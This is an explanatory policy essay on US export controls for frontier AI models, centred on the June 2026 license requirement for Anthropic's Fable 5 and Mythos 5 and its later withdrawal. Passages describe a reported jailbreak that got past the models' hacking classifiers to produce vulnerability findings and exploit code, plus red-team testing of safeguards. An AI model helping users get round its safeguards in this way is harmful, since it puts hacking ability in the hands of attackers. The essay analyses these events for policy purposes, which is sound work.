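# Licensing exports of frontier AI models quickly and on technical evidence

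## What counts as exporting an AI model, and how does export licensing work?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who abroad may have them. Most exports need no permission, but a seller may need an export license for the minority of items with military or other dangerous uses. A license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given foreign recipient. Governments have long applied these rules to machine tools, encryption software and nuclear equipment. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are a recent addition. The United States first demanded licenses for them in June 2026, in a private letter to one developer, when American law had not settled what counts as exporting a model.

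The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch power over exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and issues the licenses. Lawyers call the regulated goods dual-use because they have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses, but the term is slightly misleading because the regulations also cover purely commercial products, as the law firm Nixon Peabody pointed out in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011). Most of those products ship without a license.

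A 1995 executive order allows the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review any license application BIS receives. State looks at foreign policy, Defense at military risk and Energy mainly at nuclear matters. A department that objects can escalate the case to interagency committees and ultimately to the President. State also runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate regime for weapons and military technical data. The Treasury administers sanctions, which can forbid a transaction that BIS would allow.

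### What a license turns on

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The exporter first checks the item against BIS's control list, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Encryption software, for instance, has the code 5D002. An item that matches no entry usually needs no license. If the item matches an entry, the exporter checks that entry against the destination country, because BIS sorts countries into groups with different rules. The end user and end use can then change the answer. A product that could go to a hospital without a license may need one if the buyer is an army, or if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a missile.

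BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) shows that whether an export needs a license can depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Once BIS had classified certain encryption software, a seller could send it to a private company setting up a cloud-based store in any country except Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria without applying for a license. That permission did not cover government customers outside a list of favored countries.

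The encryption permission is an example of a general license, a standing permission for a class of exports that meet published conditions. BIS calls this a license exception. The exporter decides whether its sale meets the conditions, without government review beforehand, and is responsible if it does not. For an individual license, the exporter describes one transaction, officials review it, and BIS refuses or approves it, often with conditions on how the recipient may use the item or pass it on. Most of the argument about licensing speed is about which exports should need an individual license and which should qualify for a general one.

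An export can occur without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The recipient's nationality and location therefore both matter. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example in which the same technical information goes to three people. A Canadian in Canada may receive it without a license, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal altogether. One license can sometimes cover both an export abroad and a deemed export. In a June 2023 opinion, BIS confirmed that a license to send technology to a foreign company also covers that company's regular employees while they are on temporary assignment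 in the United States, if they meet certain criteria.

BIS can also impose a license requirement without using the control list, by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for exports that did not need one before. One provision behind these letters covers cases where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion (an item reaching a user or use the government has not allowed) to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A letter is much quicker than a published rule because BIS does not have to define a class of items. However, other companies have no way of knowing whether BIS would require a license for their products too.

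### Three ways a model can leave the country

The most familiar kind of export is a copy of the model weights, the file of numbers a model learned in training. Just Security notes that whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. Before the file was sent, an official reviewing the export would have to settle who the recipient is, how well it protects its servers, who else could reach the copy, and whether the recipient may pass it on. BIS could punish a breach afterwards, but it could not get the weights back. The control list currently has no entry written specifically for weights. A January 2025 rule created one, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*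 (2026).

With hosted access, the customer uses the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore log requests, limit how much a customer uses, adjust the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks, and close an account. A licensing agency could check all of these things and require the provider to report on them for as long as the service runs. It could not easily check who is using the model, because users can falsify their location and conceal their identity. A condition such as "no users in Russia" is therefore only as reliable as the provider's means of verifying it.

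The third route is know-how. A foreign engineer at an American laboratory may learn how the developer trains its models, read its source code, or use models that it has not released. Unreleased models may be more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards. The licensing decision here could depend on the person's nationality and job, the systems that person can open, and the records the employer keeps. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already manage such access with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, restricted access, logging, training and audits. Just Security recommends the same for AI developers. That seems sensible, although such plans work best for documents and systems, and an engineer who changes employers keeps the knowledge.

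### Is hosted access an export?

Hosted access is the ordinary way to use a model whose weights are private, and the law on it is the least settled. For years the software industry worked on the assumption that remote use is not an export. That assumption rests on three advisory opinions, letters in which BIS answers a question about a particular set of facts.

In the first, BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet falls outside the regulations, because the seller ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals on how to use the service would be an export. BIS added that the seller was not the exporter of whatever data the customer took away, since the customer received the main benefit, and that the seller did not have to ask about customers' nationality. An American still needs a license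 to provide any service, whether or not it is an export, that he or she knows will directly assist certain countries' missile programs or anyone's chemical or biological weapons. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable.

According to Nixon Peabody, BIS concluded in its 2011 opinion that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who can see customers' controlled technology, again because the provider is not the exporter. The firm remarked that this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export. The opinion is also of little use to an AI developer, because the technology its foreign engineers see is its own, so there is no customer to bear the responsibility.

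The third opinion comes closest to AI. A company had asked about an online store whose customers ran applications on the store's server and never downloaded them. BIS replied that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. That description fits a chatbot rather well, since the user sends a question and gets back an answer. DeButts (2014) concluded that the three opinions together showed how software companies could serve foreign customers from the cloud without export authorization. All three remain on BIS's public list of *Advisory Opinions*.

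In its June 2026 letter to the AI developer Anthropic, the Commerce Department nonetheless treated hosted access as a release that requires a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel, and adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and Commerce did not identify that item. The department must therefore be right on two separate legal points, that the regulations cover models and that using a model from abroad counts as exporting it.

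One argument for the department's position is that the opinions are narrower than the industry assumes. In 2009, BIS warned the company it was advising that any departure from the stated facts might change the obligations. That company sold raw computing power and could not see what its customers ran on it, whereas an AI developer supplies the capability itself. This is a fair way to distinguish the 2009 opinion, but not the 2014 one, where the customer used a finished application with all its features.

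A better argument starts from the 2014 opinion, in which BIS wrote, without elaborating, that there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement even though no software was exported. If a model tells a foreigner how to make a component on the control list, its answer transfers information necessary for producing a controlled item. Just Security argues that existing law already covers such answers, and that the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access. On this view, a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, would not automatically excuse the developer, since civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault. This argument is in tension with BIS's reasoning in 2009, when it identified the customer as the exporter because the customer benefited from the data.

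The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert in the arms regulations, found some evidence that publicly available AI models can produce controlled technical data. The testers asked plain questions of models from four leading American developers, and every model gave information in at least one category of weapon that they judged likely to count as controlled. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid providing a guide. The test does not show how often models give such answers or how much the answers would help anyone.

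Even if one accepts all of this, it supports less than Commerce claimed. A model's answer may need a license if it contains controlled information, but that does not mean a Norwegian needs one to ask the same model for help with a tax form. To require a license for all foreign use of a model, Commerce has to treat access itself as the export, which BIS declined to do in 2009 and 2014. An agency may change its reading of a statute, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to do so.

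### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would settle one of the two legal questions by adding remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act lets the government control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill does not settle whether a model is an "item".

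The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee the next day. It was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Quiver Quantitative's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House approved an earlier version by voice vote in September 2024 and sent it to the same committee. A July report, which Senator Banks' office reproduced as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed three proposals on AI chips and chipmaking equipment that were expected to join the Senate's annual defense bill, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

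Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a narrower companion bill in the Senate that December (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) says the bill covers people from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who use items on the control list through cloud infrastructure such as servers and processors. The list has no entry for models, so this version would probably not cover a hosted model until BIS added one.

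Mayer Brown takes the existence of the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today, since Congress would have little reason to add a power the agency already had. McCormick has said that BIS has no authority to require a license when someone uses advanced chips remotely. Both are some evidence of what the 2018 Act means, but I don't think they are decisive.

Legislators sometimes write a bill to remove a doubt. McCormick's office was also more cautious elsewhere in the same announcement, saying only that the Act does not explicitly address remote access.

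### The November 2026 rule on chips

BIS did regulate one kind of remote access without waiting for the Senate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers remote access to computing power. Companies based in China could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in a data center in a third country and train their own models there. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the agencies do not always follow their formal division of labor.

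Under the rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that share work over a network count together. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

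Whether the rule applies does not depend on which model a customer uses or what that model can do. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia to train its own model, but not a Chinese user who sends questions to an American model running in Virginia, however capable that model is.

The legal basis also differs, because BIS attached the license to the chips and treated remote access as their end use, so it did not have to claim that remote access is itself an export. The chips cross a border when the data center buys them. If the data center later takes on a Chinese customer, BIS can treat the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country, which the 2018 Act already covers. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's statements about earlier data center deals contestable, but the basic method is conventional. BIS cannot use this method for a model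 whose weights never leave an American server. To license foreign access to such a model, it would need either the theory in the June letter or a new statute.

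## What happened when the United States required licenses for two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released on June 9. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night. Commerce let about a hundred American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from Anthropic's own posts and from unnamed people on either side, and their accounts conflict.

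### The release and the quarrel before it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organizations that look for software flaws in order to repair them, under a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the safeguards were important.

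Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

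Public documents do not establish whether officials approved the release or simply did not object to it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintains it had the government's explicit approval. Two days earlier, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) had reported a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object.

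Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. They were in court because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. They also disagreed about who abroad could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave the first version to 12 American companies, and then to about 40 more. It later sent the government a list of 111 further organizations, many of them overseas, which officials approved. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

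According to the White House, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June 12 letter, because of that foreign company. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut the company off without any such threat. Either way, officials had considered export controls before anyone reported a jailbreak.

### The letter of June 12

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut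 down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Officials said they had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. People close to the company deny that it refused. Both sides may be describing the same calls, because Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to matter much, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn by mid-afternoon could easily have taken that as a refusal.

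The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. It was an is-informed letter that required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before exporting either model, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign national in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

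Lutnick's legal ground was that officials saw a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also relied on a power in the 2018 Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies, which Commerce had never used before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation he cited concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licenses for every foreign person worldwide.

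The stated reason for the letter was diversion, but a jailbreak prompted it. To judge the risk of diversion, officials need to know who can reach the model and how well the developer screens them. Judging a jailbreak also requires knowing what users can get from the model that they could not get elsewhere. The two are connected because a jailbreak of a public model would help a foreign spy with an ordinary account, but nobody in the government publicly made that argument or showed how much the jailbreak would help a spy.

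### Why Americans lost access too

The license requirement for Fable 5 applied to anyone abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States, except permanent residents. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would at best have kept out users abroad. To identify foreign nationals inside the United States, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, which email addresses and payment cards don't show.

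Applying for licenses was not a workable solution, because an individual license covers a given recipient and Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company also could not simply keep the models running for its own staff, because many employees are foreign nationals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that controls of this kind could lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

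Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., though Anthropic's older models kept working. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the users affected included the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, and politicians in France took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own models.

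Officials may have intended the worldwide shutdown. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, they had already asked the company to take both models down for everybody, and the letter had that effect. The lawyers who drafted it may also have overlooked that AI companies do not check their users' citizenship.

### How strong was the evidence?

Diversion was a plausible risk. Anthropic had been warning for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis. There is much less evidence that anyone had diverted the models. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain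 how it gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

The accounts of the jailbreak differ more. Sacks said it gave users a working cyber weapon. Administration officials claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that it gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its longer account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still classed the episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

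Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, which is probably the first comparison a licensing official would want to see. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also named eight models, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, that could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon's report did not show that Fable 5 offered a foreign intelligence service anything new. Because Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, American controls could not have kept it from anyone.

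This is good evidence against the claim that Amazon had unlocked Mythos. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more ambitious attacker might have got further with the same method. Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much guidance it gave them, and a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the code that contains it.

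Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Moussouris's opinion is more useful than the letter because she had seen the report, although Anthropic chose whom to show it to. A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* still listed the severity of the jailbreak among the things outsiders didn't know.

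Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier against the reported technique. The company said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these, but one is needed to judge the classifier because blocking every request would also score over 99%. The published rate covers only this technique, not Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general.

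The only independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published anything about these tests, so the only public account of its conclusion comes from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards it was testing.

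If Anthropic reported that conclusion accurately, it is awkward for Commerce, because the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had on June 12, when Lutnick judged the risk unacceptable. CAISI may have reached this view only afterwards, or officials may have thought that even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. Officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cited, but no developer could have met that condition.

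### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Fortune reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how serious future jailbreaks are.

The first result was a second letter from Lutnick, on June 26, with an annex listing the American institutions that could have Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model without a license. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the diversion risks and that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place. Axios'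 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The arrangement resembled a general license, except that an institution had to be on Lutnick's list to use it.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. Keeping it unavailable makes sense if officials were worried about diversion, because they can vet a hundred named organizations but not the general public. But Anthropic had only ever given Mythos to vetted organizations, and the June 12 letter cut them off along with everyone else. A narrower first letter could have spared the vetted American organizations two weeks without Mythos.

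On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which he credited BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes another post, in which he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

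Lutnick's letter to Anthropic that day tied the decision to three commitments, according to the Reuters account in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic would:

- look for security risks and address them without waiting to be asked
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

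In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to share significant jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint research, and set aside significant computing power for government testing.

Commerce also kept the power to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane quoted this clause in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and observed that the letter sets no criteria for using it and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The phrase "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything. Officials also still had a say in who got access to Mythos 5. Although Anthropic no longer needed a license for the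 model, it said on the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have it.

### What Congress asked

While both models were still offline, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a June 18 letter with 12 questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published it as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the people who had carried them out. They wanted to know whether other models, including ones with downloadable weights, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what the criteria were for lifting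 the requirement or granting a license, how long each would take, and who would decide.

These are sensible questions, and a department that had worked from written criteria could have answered most of them in an afternoon. The members asked for a reply by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have replied publicly, though it may have answered privately or in the classified briefing the members offered to attend.

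Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave some answers at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. His prepared statement, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered enforcement, tariffs and connected cars but did not mention Anthropic. Members raised the case. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the June 12 decision had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, because an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that a license application can involve. Those three departments may review an application to send one item to one foreign buyer, but they had no formal part in a decision that cut off every foreign user of two models.

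Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy, and Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI, handles that.

This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post of June 30, in which he credited BIS with the evaluation. CAISI may test what a model can do and BIS may then judge who might misuse it, which would be a reasonable division of work, though Kessler did not describe it that way. He also did not say when CAISI did its assessment or what it found. Amazon's warning reached Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any assessment of the jailbreak itself must have taken about a day. An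 assessment of the model's general abilities could have been older, but then it would have existed when Anthropic released the models on June 9, and the government would have to explain why it waited.

*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." For now, he pointed to the President's June executive order, under which developers may voluntarily show new models to the government before release. He added that companies have now seen that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores this option.

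### What was technical and what was bargained

Testing could have settled the central dispute about Fable 5, which was whether the bypass gave users abilities that weaker models lack. An assessor with access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and a few competitors could have compared them on the same tasks. Tests could also measure how well the new classifier performs, including how often it raises false alarms and how it responds to variations on the reported technique. Anthropic published partial results on both points, and the government published none. Determining whether a foreign intelligence service was using the models would instead require account records and intelligence work.

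The list of a hundred organizations and the promises about future models came out of negotiation, and no test could have produced them. Most of the promises have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to export on June 30, since early access to the next model does not make the current one harder to jailbreak. The government may have had good reasons to want that access, but Commerce obtained the commitments while holding back a product that Anthropic badly needed to sell. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the new classifier would have been enough to end the controls without those commitments.

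Bloomberg published the June 12 letter, and reporters have quoted from the two that followed, but Amazon's report, CAISI's results and the names in the annex do not appear to be public. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are also undisclosed. Commerce has not explained what level of capability, or what kind of jailbreak, would lead it to send another such letter. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, but did not say how that level would be measured.

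## Why replace negotiated decisions, and what can be said for them?

When Lutnick sent his June 12 letter, the government already had the outline of a procedure for reviewing powerful models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, invites developers to show officials their most capable models before release. The order covers hacking abilities rather than exports, but officials have since used it, along with private requests and the threat of export controls, to influence who gets a frontier model and when.

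### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are covered. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

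The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model before the public does. A developer that follows the procedure could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell it generally.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

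The disclaimer limits only its own section of the order, and a later clause preserves whatever powers departments already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send the June 12 letter under the 2018 Act without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who made the voluntary review compulsory.

### The unpublished framework

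Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on August 4, but did not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked for its release (Stan, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

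Public knowledge of the terms comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several offices share the review. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), models with downloadable weights are exempt, but officials told companies they were considering including them.

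There is even less information about foreigners, as the order does not mention foreign users or governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. This matters because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. A foreign company has nothing to consult to find out whether it will be able to buy the next American model.

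The White House announced a different agreement on September 30, when six large companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Foreign customers can learn little from the agreement about their own access.

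### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had to release its next model, GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Lutnick discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

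The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each name. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI wrote more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Nobody has said publicly whether officials rejected anyone.

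OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, "global partners" and others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the first recipients as a small set of US companies. If that is right, foreign customers were no better off than if Commerce had required a license and denied it.

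CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a green light: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

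### Chip licenses for a share of revenue

The administration had already negotiated export permission for AI chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 chip to China would require a license. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China in return for licenses. Nvidia then told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%.

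Both payments were legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. In January 2026 the administration made the H200 arrangement more formal. BIS published a rule providing for case-by-case review of applications for chips below stated performance limits. The rule required independent testing in the United States and capped the volume going to China at half of what the seller supplied to American customers. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for chips meant for use there. Because chips bound for China had to come to the United States for testing, the government could collect its share as an import duty.

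Demanding 15% of the revenue from H20 sales did not make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military, so it could not justify selling a chip that was too dangerous. If the chip was safe to sell, there was no security reason to demand the money. Anthropic's promises to share jailbreaks and give early access to future models were at least related to security. However, the January rule gave chip sellers numbers they could check their products against, and AI developers still have no such numbers.

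### Is the voluntary scheme a license in practice?

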